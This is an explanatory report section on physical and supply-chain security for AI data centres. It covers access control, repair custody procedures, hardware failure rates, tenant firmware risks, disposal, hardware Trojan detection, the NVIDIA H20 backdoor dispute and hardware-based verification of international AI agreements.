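An inspection or attestation describes a server at one moment. Whether the result stays true over the following years depends largely on who can open the server. Most of those people are there legitimately, to replace failed parts, lay cables or mend pumps.

AI sites have little official guidance on controlling access and repairs, because the work that Guo and Tomlinson left to a separate effort is at an early stage. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists a discussion of facility construction and of physical and personnel security, and a talk on a RAND standard for Security Level 3. For now, the most useful public documents are Google's description of its data centres and the SL5 draft.

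### From the fence to the rack

A data centre normally has several barriers, one inside another: a fence with a vehicle gate, a guarded entrance, a locked data hall, and sometimes a cage or a locked door on each rack. Each barrier should let through fewer people than the one outside it. A driver delivering diesel has to pass the gate but doesn't need to enter the data hall, and an electrician working in the data hall doesn't need a key to the racks. Every door should record who opened it and when, so that investigators who later find a swapped part have a short list of people to question.

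Google counts six layers of physical controls at its sites. These mostly stop outsiders, but Google also plans for an attacker who already has legitimate access to the data-centre floor, such as a bribed technician.

### The last arm's length

Google uses the term "physical-to-logical space" for the gap between a person within reach of a machine and the software running on it. Google removes or disables exposed ports and locks the remaining ones in firmware, so that a passer-by can't plug in a USB stick. It encrypts stored data and monitors drives for tampering. In some cases it puts racks in locked enclosures that can trigger an alarm.

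On each machine, the BMC or a program in the operating system also records and reports logins, newly inserted devices and alarms from tamper sensors. Altered BMC firmware could suppress these reports, so Google trusts them more where a hardware root of trust has verified that firmware.

Software then acts on the reports without waiting for a guard. Google gives the example of a rack-door alarm combined with a signal that someone has opened a server's case. In response, the affected programs can shut down and wipe sensitive data, the network can cut off the rack, and the work can move to other machines.

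Requiring two signals together reduces false alarms. If each of 1,000 racks had a 1% chance per day of a false door alarm and an independent 1% chance of a false case alarm, staff would see about 20 false alarms a day. Both would occur in the same rack on the same day only about once every ten days. But a real repair also produces both signals, so the system needs a record of which racks have an approved repair. An attacker with a genuine repair ticket could then open the case without triggering a wipe.

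Google wrote this account and last updated it in May 2024. It includes no test results and no count of racks with locked enclosures. Its conclusion that an intruder at a machine "can't extract any data" is too strong, because it holds only if the sensors detect every intrusion. A case switch, for instance, records nothing while the server is unplugged unless the switch has a battery. In June 2026 Google still listed physical-to-logical controls, now including "task-based access control", and said that technicians may access machines only for a valid business reason.

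### Rooms built to intelligence standards

Thiergart and colleagues start from ICD 705, the US directive on rooms where intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive information. They call such a room a Red Zone and want every machine with network access to protected models to be inside one.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous, soundproofed barrier, with windows only where safety codes require them. People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, multi-factor authentication, and sensors that detect anyone following another person in. Staff with the highest of five vetting levels may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors' engineers, needs a continuous escort.

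Electronic equipment gives off weak radio signals that can reveal the data it processes, so the room needs shielding. Racks that process the most sensitive models also need shielded enclosures that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that data centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against these signals outside classified sites.

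| | Google's account | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may reach a machine | Staff with a valid business reason | Two people with the highest vetting level, plus anyone they escort |
| Rack | Locked enclosure in some cases | Shielded enclosure for the most sensitive models |
| Response to an alarm | Software can wipe data or isolate the rack | Someone responds within 5 or 15 minutes |

The 15-minute limit applies when staff have locked the protected material in approved containers. A running AI server is closer to the five-minute case. Even five minutes may be too long, since defeating a seal or pulling out a drive usually takes far less time. A site that builds Red Zones should therefore also have an automatic response like Google's.

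### What the rules cost

Keeping two people in one Red Zone around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, or more than eight full-time staff before allowing for holidays and sickness. The rules also slow ordinary work. Technicians can't bring in phones or wireless scanners. The draft's ban on "collaborative computing devices" covers cameras, so a site that wants photographs of each repair would need to approve a wired camera as an exception or take the server to another room.

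Vetting adds a further delay. Thiergart and colleagues propose a disclosure form modelled on the US government's, with interviews at the top two levels and new checks every 13 months at the highest level. They acknowledge that a private company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart (2025) argued in *Security*, a talk from the year before, that US clearance processes are too slow for AI companies, which also depend heavily on foreign staff. These objections are strongest for researchers. A site has far fewer technicians who open servers, so vetting them thoroughly is more realistic.

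The two-person rule only partly compensates for imperfect vetting. If two of a site's 100 vetted technicians work for an attacker, random pairing would assign them to the same repair an average of once in every 4,950 repairs. At 14 repairs a day, that would happen about once a year, and sooner if they could influence the schedule. Sites should let only a small group of technicians open servers that hold model weights, and should require a third person to review the records of each repair.

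The vestibules, door logs and paired repairs are probably worth the cost for buyers who don't expect a top-priority operation by a leading state, but shielding is much harder for them to justify.

### When someone else owns the building

A colocation provider rents space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. The provider hires the guards, holds the master keys and decides who else may rent space. The customer may have little evidence of how well the provider controls access. Even Apple's auditors did not test the access controls of the colocation providers Apple uses.

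Customers can add their own barriers inside the provider's. A locked cage should extend below the raised floor and above the false ceiling, and the customer should receive its alarms and camera feeds. The contract should require advance notice of entry, an escort, and copies of the door logs. Electricians and fire crews sometimes have to enter without notice, so the racks also need seals, and staff should inspect the equipment after any such visit.

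Many providers offer "remote hands", a service in which their technicians do small jobs for customers. This is much cheaper than sending someone at night, but it lets a person the customer has never vetted work next to the servers. Customers should limit the service to work outside the case, such as reconnecting a cable.

A Red Zone would be very hard to create around a few racks in a shared hall. The customer would need its own hardened room, and the provider's cooling and power engineers would need escorts whenever they worked in it. Leasing a whole building is more realistic.

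Companies that rent servers rather than space have even less control over repairs. In the training run described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the team attributed one group of node failures to power faults, and the provider promptly dealt with most of these failures. Even when the provider responds promptly, a tenant may not know whether anyone opened the machine. Tenants should ask for notice of every repair and withhold keys from a repaired machine until it passes a new attestation.

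### How often AI hardware fails

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model in 2024. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or nearly eight a day. Meta (2025) attributes more than 66% of the interruptions to hardware failures.

More recent failure rates per GPU are somewhat higher. Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, recorded 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200s. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a Meta cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) gives planning figures for another Meta design: one fault per 20,000 hours for each two-GPU tray, plus one rack-level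 fault per 10,000 hours.

The table converts these figures to a site with 100,000 GPUs.

| Source | Basis | Events a day per 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 run, 2024 | Unexpected interruptions, 16,384 GPUs | 47 |
| Lablup | Recorded failures, 504 GPUs | 61 |
| Quirk and colleagues | Planning figures, 73,728 GPUs | 63 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 80 |

The sources measure slightly different things, and Lablup's sample is small, but their figures are fairly close. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives one failure per 50,000 hours for an H100, or 48 a day across 100,000 GPUs.

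### From failures to swapped parts

Most failures don't require anyone to open a server. Ten of Lablup's 17 failures had an identified GPU error code. For these, NVIDIA recommended resetting the GPU in six cases, rebooting the server in two, and restarting the program in two. *Leto* (2026) cites one study in which restarting training on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures and another in which restarting the training processes resolved 73%, so the share that a restart resolves varies widely between clusters.

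A site that replaces 5% of its 100,000 accelerators a year would make about 14 swaps a day, but the true rate could be very different. At the 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, it would make about one a day. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites much higher hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many cases requiring repair by the vendor.

Each swap is a chance to introduce an altered part or remove a genuine one. If a site with 100,000 accelerators replaces 5% of them a year, it will make 25,000 swaps in five years. Up to a quarter of its accelerators will then have arrived as spares, and a buyer who inspects only the original delivery will miss them. Replacing drives, power supplies and network cards adds many more swaps.

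Staff also can't plan most of these repairs. *Don't Predict, Prioritize* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that nobody can accurately predict when a particular GPU will fail, but 64% of later failures occurred in the 5% of servers that its system ranked as riskiest. Operators can use such a ranking to decide how many spares to keep and where, but they still need vetted technicians available at night.

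### Buying time for careful repairs

Technicians are most likely to skip checks when a failed part is holding up a training run. Spare capacity reduces this pressure. Quirk and colleagues compared six arrangements, and the most productive kept eight of each rack's 72 GPUs in reserve. If a tray fails, the rack can carry on with a spare while the repair waits for two authorised people.

Their figures also show how much capacity would be lost to slower repairs without such spares. The design has 1,024 racks, and they assume an average repair time of 24 hours. If one failed tray takes its whole rack out of service, about 4.6% of the racks are waiting for repair at any time. Security checks that added 12 hours to the average repair would raise this to about 6.8%. Spare trays in the rack prevent most of that loss.

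### A repair procedure

The following procedure treats a repair as a short custody record of its own:

1. Monitoring software opens a ticket after a reset and a reboot have failed to clear the fault. A second person approves it. The ticket identifies the server, the part, the technicians and the permitted time.
2. The operator moves work off the server, erases its temporary keys and suspends its admission certificate.
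3. Two vetted technicians open the case and photograph the inside. If a vendor's engineer does the work, they escort the engineer throughout.
4. The technicians take a spare from locked stock and check its seal and serial number. The spare has already passed the same inspection as a new delivery.
5. They photograph the result, close the case and update the component record with a delta certificate or the manufacturer's equivalent.
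6. On an isolated network, staff install current firmware and compare the whole server with its updated record. Every component that supports attestation must pass again before the server gets its certificate back.
7. The technicians seal the old part in a numbered bag and sign it into a locked store.

The ticket needs a second source of evidence because someone who controls a BMC can report a false fault and so choose which server a technician opens. Checks should also cover more than the new part, because a technician who opens the case to replace a power supply could swap a network card or fit an interposer beside a memory module. The photographs matter because the interposer would not appear in the component record.

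In NVIDIA's rack-scale systems, replacing one faulty GPU can also mean replacing the other GPUs and the CPU on its board.

If two technicians spend two hours on each of 14 swaps a day, the work takes 56 working hours, or 84 if a vendor's engineer also attends each swap. Operators may find it hard to do without the engineer. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training on about 2,000 accelerators, reports that schedules for outside servicing were the main limit on how quickly nodes returned to use.

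### Spares and repeat failures

A site that makes 14 swaps a day and waits 60 days for deliveries needs about 840 accelerators in stock. These spares deserve as much protection as the servers, because an attacker who alters one can expect technicians to install it. Staff should pick spares at random, so that nobody can predict which server will get which part. They should also count the stock regularly and check serial numbers against purchase records. Warranty replacements may be refurbished parts with an earlier owner, so the buyer should ask about this and inspect them with particular care.

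Failures often cluster in a few machines. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from training. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent data corruption to seven servers, and some of the investigations took several days. Because sabotage can look like an ordinary defect, a server that needs its third repair in a year should get a full inspection before anyone replaces another part.

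Salpekar and colleagues also developed a test for such servers that runs the same training task several times, with every source of randomness removed, and compares the results. A healthy server gives identical results each time. Operators could run this test after a repair, though it would miss a part that produces errors only under conditions the test doesn't create.

### What to do with the old part

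A failed part can still contain secrets. Drives keep their data without power, unlike an accelerator's main memory. Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware bug that left solid-state drives readable but impossible to overwrite. If the operator encrypted such a drive from the start and kept the key elsewhere, destroying the key protects the data. Otherwise, the operator has to destroy the drive.

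Manufacturers usually want a failed part back before they honour the warranty. Buyers should negotiate the right to keep failed drives that held model weights, even if this costs more. Accelerators are expensive enough that most buyers will want to return failed ones. Staff should record the handover as they would for an outgoing shipment, and confirm with the manufacturer that the serial number it received matches the one they sent.

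Staff should also remove the old accelerator's identity from the verifier's list. The manufacturer may repair the accelerator and send it to another customer, and its signing key will still work. If the identity stays on the list, someone with a forged CPU report could combine it with the accelerator's genuine GPU report to make a server elsewhere appear to be in the original owner's building.

### Machines passed between tenants

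Cloud companies also rent out whole servers, known as bare metal. The tenant may get enough control to change the firmware before handing the server back for the next customer.

Eclypsium tested this danger on IBM's SoftLayer cloud and published the results in February 2019 as Cloudborne. Its researchers rented a server, noted its serial number, installed BMC firmware with one harmless bit changed, and added a user account to the BMC. They returned the server and then rented others until they got the same one back. IBM had removed the account, but the altered firmware was still there. A hostile tenant could have left malicious firmware in the same way.

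IBM rated the problem low severity. It said that between customers it would reinstall factory firmware on every BMC, erase the logs and create new passwords. The low rating is hard to understand, since an implant in the BMC could give one customer control of the next customer's server.

Some cloud companies have since built protection into the hardware. Amazon says a security chip in its Nitro servers prevents tenants from changing the motherboard's firmware. Oracle says its servers use a separate root-of-trust card to reinstall firmware between tenants. Blocking changes is safer than reinstalling firmware afterwards. Neither company's account proves that every component in a GPU server has the same protection, so tenants should ask about the GPUs, network cards and drives separately.

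Guo and Tomlinson still list bare-metal rental as a threat to firmware. They also warn that if the operator has not properly cleared a GPU's memory, the next tenant may be able to see the previous tenant's data. In an AI server, that data could include model weights or customers' prompts.

Between tenants, the provider should therefore erase the drives' keys, clear the GPUs' memory, reset all BMC accounts and settings, and reinstall firmware through a root of trust. It should then attest the server and compare it with its component record. The server earns nothing during this work, so providers of short rentals have a reason to skip steps. A tenant can request attestation with its own nonce before loading any weights, but attestation won't reveal an implant in a component that can't attest.

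### Resale and disposal

In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Morgan Stanley's wealth-management business $35 million over equipment it had discarded. The company had hired a moving firm to take away thousands of drives and servers. The firm had no experience of destroying data, and Morgan Stanley failed to monitor its work. The firm sold some of the equipment, and devices that still held customers' data ended up on an internet auction site.

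An AI company selling servers should erase or remove the drives before the equipment leaves its control. NIST's SP 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (revised in 2025), distinguishes clearing, which protects against simple recovery methods, from purging, which should prevent recovery even with laboratory techniques. Drives that held weights need purging or physical destruction. Staff should also reset the BMCs and TPMs, revoke the servers' admission certificates and remove their devices from every verifier's list. Otherwise, the seller's systems would still trust the machines after the sale.

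A used server's platform and device certificates may still be valid, but they don't show who has owned the machine or whether someone has extracted its keys. A used server is probably acceptable for experiments with public models, but the saving is unlikely to justify the risk if the machine will handle valuable weights.

When equipment has no resale value, the owner can have it shredded. Two people should check each serial number against the inventory and watch the destruction, because a recycler could resell the parts instead. Accelerators need particular care, since a smuggler could list working chips as destroyed and ship them abroad. A recycler's certificate of destruction proves little unless an independent witness saw the listed parts go into the shredder.

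## When the chip or its maker cannot be trusted

The controls described so far assume that the chips were sound when they left the factory. If someone altered a chip's circuits before then, the chip would still be compromised even if its custody record were perfect from the factory to its destruction.

Comparing the chip with a known-good one doesn't reveal a change to the design, because both chips contain it. Attestation doesn't reveal it either, because an accelerator signs hashes of its firmware, and those hashes don't cover an extra circuit. The hashes still match the reference values and the maker did certify the signing key, so the report passes.

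### What a hardware Trojan is

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Many have a trigger, which keeps the Trojan inactive until a chosen signal or date, and a payload, which does the damage. In an accelerator, the payload could leak keys from the root of trust, return slightly wrong numbers or stop the chip.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to activate a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, a tester trying a billion values a second would need up to 585 years to reach it.

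A dishonest engineer, someone who tampers with the design software, or a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks could add a Trojan during design. The designer then sends the foundry a layout file with the position of every transistor and wire. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) points out that an attacker could alter this file on its way to the foundry or in the foundry's storage. An employee with access to the file could do this alone. Foundry staff could also alter the manufacturing process or the masks, which are the stencils for printing the layout on silicon.

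*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice. The studies below rely on examples that researchers created themselves. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a well-made Trojan would be very hard to find.

### Comparing a chip with its design

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) provides the best public evidence on finding Trojans. It compared four chips, each from a different manufacturing generation, with their design files. The industry labels these generations in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer, denser chip.

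*Detecting manipulations in microchips*, from Ruhr University Bochum, describes a test of Trojan detection. Because nobody can add a Trojan to a finished chip, one researcher altered the design files instead, making ten changes at random positions in each. Some changes imitated the addition of a logic cell, one of the small standard blocks from which designers build a chip, and others imitated the replacement of one cell by another. Colleagues then searched for the changes without knowing what or where they were.

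The search took four steps:

1. The team milled away most of the silicon on the back of the chip and etched off the rest.
2. They photographed the exposed bottom layer, which contains the logic cells, with a scanning electron microscope.
3. Software joined the pictures and aligned them with the design file.
4. The software looked for logic cells where the design had only filler, and compared each logic cell with a reference picture of its type.

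| Generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms. A person could check a few hundred suspicious cells in a few days, so this is a good result for chips of that size and age.

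The method destroys the chip, so a buyer can never image the accelerators it will use. This matters less for a Trojan in the masks than for implants on circuit boards, because all chips made from one set of masks share the same layout and imaging a single chip could reveal the Trojan. An attacker could avoid this by making a second set of masks for selected customers. A leading state could afford the second set, which would cost millions of dollars for an advanced chip.

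A buyer also needs the design files, which accelerator makers keep secret. The maker could compare the chip with the files itself or give them to an independent laboratory. Either would be a useful check on the foundry but not much of a check on the maker. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original design is free of Trojans, and if the maker had put one there, the chip would still match its design file.

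Size is another obstacle. The area of interest on the 28 nm chip was just under one square millimetre, while a large GPU measures about 800 square millimetres. At the same speed, one microscope would need more than three years to image it. Faster microscopes exist, and a laboratory could use several, but current accelerators also have much smaller features, and even at 28 nm a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells.

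### Cells that look alike

Some of the difficulty would remain even with perfect images. Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the 2023 images with software that compares the positions of vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots. The software found all 40 changes and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips.

They then searched for pairs of cells that do different jobs but have the same pattern of vias. The 28 nm chip's cell library had five such pairs, the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each, and the 65 nm library had none. A typical pair is a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it. The changes planted in 2023 were random, so they were probably easier to find than the swaps a knowledgeable attacker would choose.

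To show what such an attacker could do, the team designed a backdoor (a hidden way around a device's security) for Ibex, an open-source processor core that OpenTitan also uses. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, so any program could read keys that only the firmware should be able to reach. The team simulated this backdoor but did not manufacture it. Testing whether an ordinary program could read protected memory would reveal it, and adding a trigger to hide it would require many more swaps.

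Chip designers can avoid look-alike cells without making the chip much larger or slower. An attacker with full control of the foundry would still have other options, such as changing the doping, the impurities that determine how silicon conducts. Such changes may not show in ordinary images. Dorschel and colleagues conclude that no practical defence exists against an attacker with unrestricted control of manufacturing.

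### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

An American buyer who worries about the foundry can at least ask NVIDIA to check its chips, but a Chinese buyer may distrust NVIDIA itself or suspect the US government of acting through it.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, an accelerator NVIDIA designed for China to comply with US export rules. In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It also said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. The regulator told NVIDIA to explain the risks and submit supporting material.

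NVIDIA denied the allegation the same evening. Its chief security officer then published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that hackers could exploit a hidden control. The post cites the Clipper chip of 1993, a US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. It endorses independent validation but includes no test results, design information or outside review of the H20.

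According to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*, the state media outlet Yuyuan Tantian alleged that a hardware backdoor could allow "remote shutdown", and People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs". According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, the regulator claimed to have information about a backdoor, but its statement gives no technical details. Nvidia's denial doesn't include technical evidence either, so a buyer has none from either side.

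Probably no proof would have satisfied both sides. NVIDIA would have had to give a rival government the layout of a valuable chip and explain every circuit. Chinese engineers would then have had to image samples much denser than any in the 2023 study. Even a clean result would not have ruled out a shutdown function added later, because NVIDIA holds the keys that sign new firmware.

China responded by advising companies against buying the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). This is a sensible precaution for a government that can't check the chip, whether or not the backdoor exists, but it is less attractive to companies that need the computing power. Alibaba and ByteDance still wanted NVIDIA's more powerful H200 after the US moved to allow its sale, according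 to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* The US approval of January 2026 requires an outside laboratory to test the chips' technical capabilities, which does little to address China's concern.

### Checking a rival's data centre

Governments would face the same problem if they agreed to limit AI development and wanted to verify each other's compliance. The inspected country might control the chips, and the inspectors might supply the monitoring equipment, so each side would have reason to suspect the other's hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges of relying on features built into AI chips. They and others therefore propose monitoring the chips from outside.

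One group of proposals, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), puts the accelerator in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data going in or out passes through this processor. It could confirm, for example, that a developer trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls for an open-source design that anyone can audit, and a supply chain that all the parties secure and monitor.

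*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a version that works even if nobody trusts the inside of the accelerator. The guarantee processor replaces the network card, so it handles the data itself and doesn't depend on the accelerator's reports. But it would not detect an accelerator that returns slightly wrong numbers unless someone repeated the calculation.

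This design requires trusting a simpler chip instead of a very complex one. The simpler chip might not need the most advanced manufacturing. If so, inspectors could have it made at 40 nm or above, where imaging found every planted change in a 2023 test. But encrypting traffic at the speed of a modern accelerator might require a newer process.

Petrie and Aarne consider tamper-evident enclosures sufficient for checking past work, since inspectors would notice if someone had opened many of them. To enforce limits on future work, the enclosure would also have to disable the accelerator permanently when someone tampers with it, because a government could otherwise openly break the seals and carry on. Such a mechanism is a kill switch, which China accused NVIDIA of hiding. The FlexHEG proposal keeps the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.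 However, the guarantee processor could also block the accelerator if the owner failed to install a required update, and updates might be due every three months. Several governments might have to approve each update, which would make it harder for one of them to abuse the system.

Recomputation doesn't require trust in the accelerators that did the original work. The developer saves the state of a training run at regular intervals and gives inspectors a hash of each saved state. The inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat those parts of the training on other hardware, and compare the results. The hashes prevent the developer from changing the saved states after learning which intervals the inspectors chose.

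The other hardware has to be in a facility that both sides trust not to leak the model or falsify the result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such a facility "a tall order". Running each sample on both an American and a Chinese accelerator and accepting only matching results might make this easier, because neither side would have to trust the other's chip to calculate correctly. To protect the model, the facility could have no network connection and release only a pass or fail.

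| Proposal | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually trusted facility | Secure data centres that one side controls | A site, hardware and guards that both sides accept |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Enclosures for small security modules | One that suits a hot AI server and its repairs |
| Guarantee processor | A prototype that measures power use | An audited processor that handles the accelerator's data |
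| Recomputing samples | Repeat runs on a company's own machines | A trusted cluster, and tests for code or data designed to cheat |

Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to circumvent most technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews much closer to ready, though how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

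Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027. They roughly estimated that 3.7 to 7.9 years would pass between the manufacturer starting work on new accelerators with a built-in guarantee processor and those accelerators replacing older ones at the frontier. Adding the processor to existing machines would be quicker but would leave more ways to bypass it.

### Living with hardware that may be bad

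A buyer who can't wait for these designs can assume that some of the hardware is malicious and limit the damage. No single measure protects all three of data secrecy, correct results and machine availability, and some improve one at the expense of another.

| Measure | Secrecy | Correctness | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two encryptors in series | Protects the link if either one is sound | Can detect altered traffic, not wrong calculations | Slightly worse |
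| No outside network | Blocks theft over the internet | No protection | Blocks remote shutdown commands, not timers |
| Physical cap on outgoing data | Protects large files, not keys | No protection | No protection |
| Recomputing on another maker's hardware | Worse, since more hardware handles the data | Detects errors in the sampled work | No protection by itself |
| Accelerators from several makers | Worse if each one handles the weights | Makes cross-checks possible | Keeps part of the site running |

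With two encryptors in series, the first encrypts the data and the second encrypts the result. A malicious second encryptor receives only encrypted data, and if the first secretly sends the data unencrypted, the second still encrypts it. The makers have to be independent, because two brands with the same encryption chip could share one Trojan. A malicious first encryptor might also leak a little information through the timing of its messages, which the second may pass on unchanged. The link works only when both devices do, so if each is available 99.9% of the time, expected downtime rises from about 9 hours a year to about 17.

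Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even this arrangement can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states. An isolated network within one site avoids that question and prevents an outsider from sending a shutdown signal directly to a Trojan. The signal could still arrive inside training data or a software update, and a Trojan set to activate on a certain date would not need one.

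A physical cap limits how much data a malicious chip can send out through the permitted connection. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the connection carries at most 1 megabit per second. Copying them would take about six months, even if the thief used the whole connection. The same connection could carry roughly 20,000 words a second, enough for many researchers to use the model. The hardware has to enforce the cap, for example through a link that can't run any faster, because a compromised machine could change a software setting.

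The cap does almost nothing to protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would pass through the same connection in less than a millisecond. If a thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights, for instance from a stolen drive, they need only the key to read it. Operators should therefore keep the keys to stored copies away from the accelerators where possible, and change them whenever a drive goes missing. Because of the cap, Thiergart and colleagues would move bigger files between sites on encrypted physical media, and they acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible.

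Recomputation is the main defence against wrong results. Recomputing a random sample of about 300 steps is very likely to expose a Trojan that corrupts 1% of the steps in a training run, but would probably miss one that corrupts only a few steps in a million. Accelerators from different makers also round numbers differently, so the operator has to allow small discrepancies, and an attacker could keep the errors within that allowance. When two results clearly disagree, the operator needs a third machine to find out which is wrong.

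Spare machines of the same model are no defence against a kill switch, because they contain the same circuit. Only accelerators from another maker would keep working, and even those could fail if the Trojan came from a foundry that both makers use. Most companies would find it too expensive to keep a second fleet large enough to continue frontier training. A smaller fleet that can run trained models is more realistic, and would keep essential services going while the company looked for replacements.
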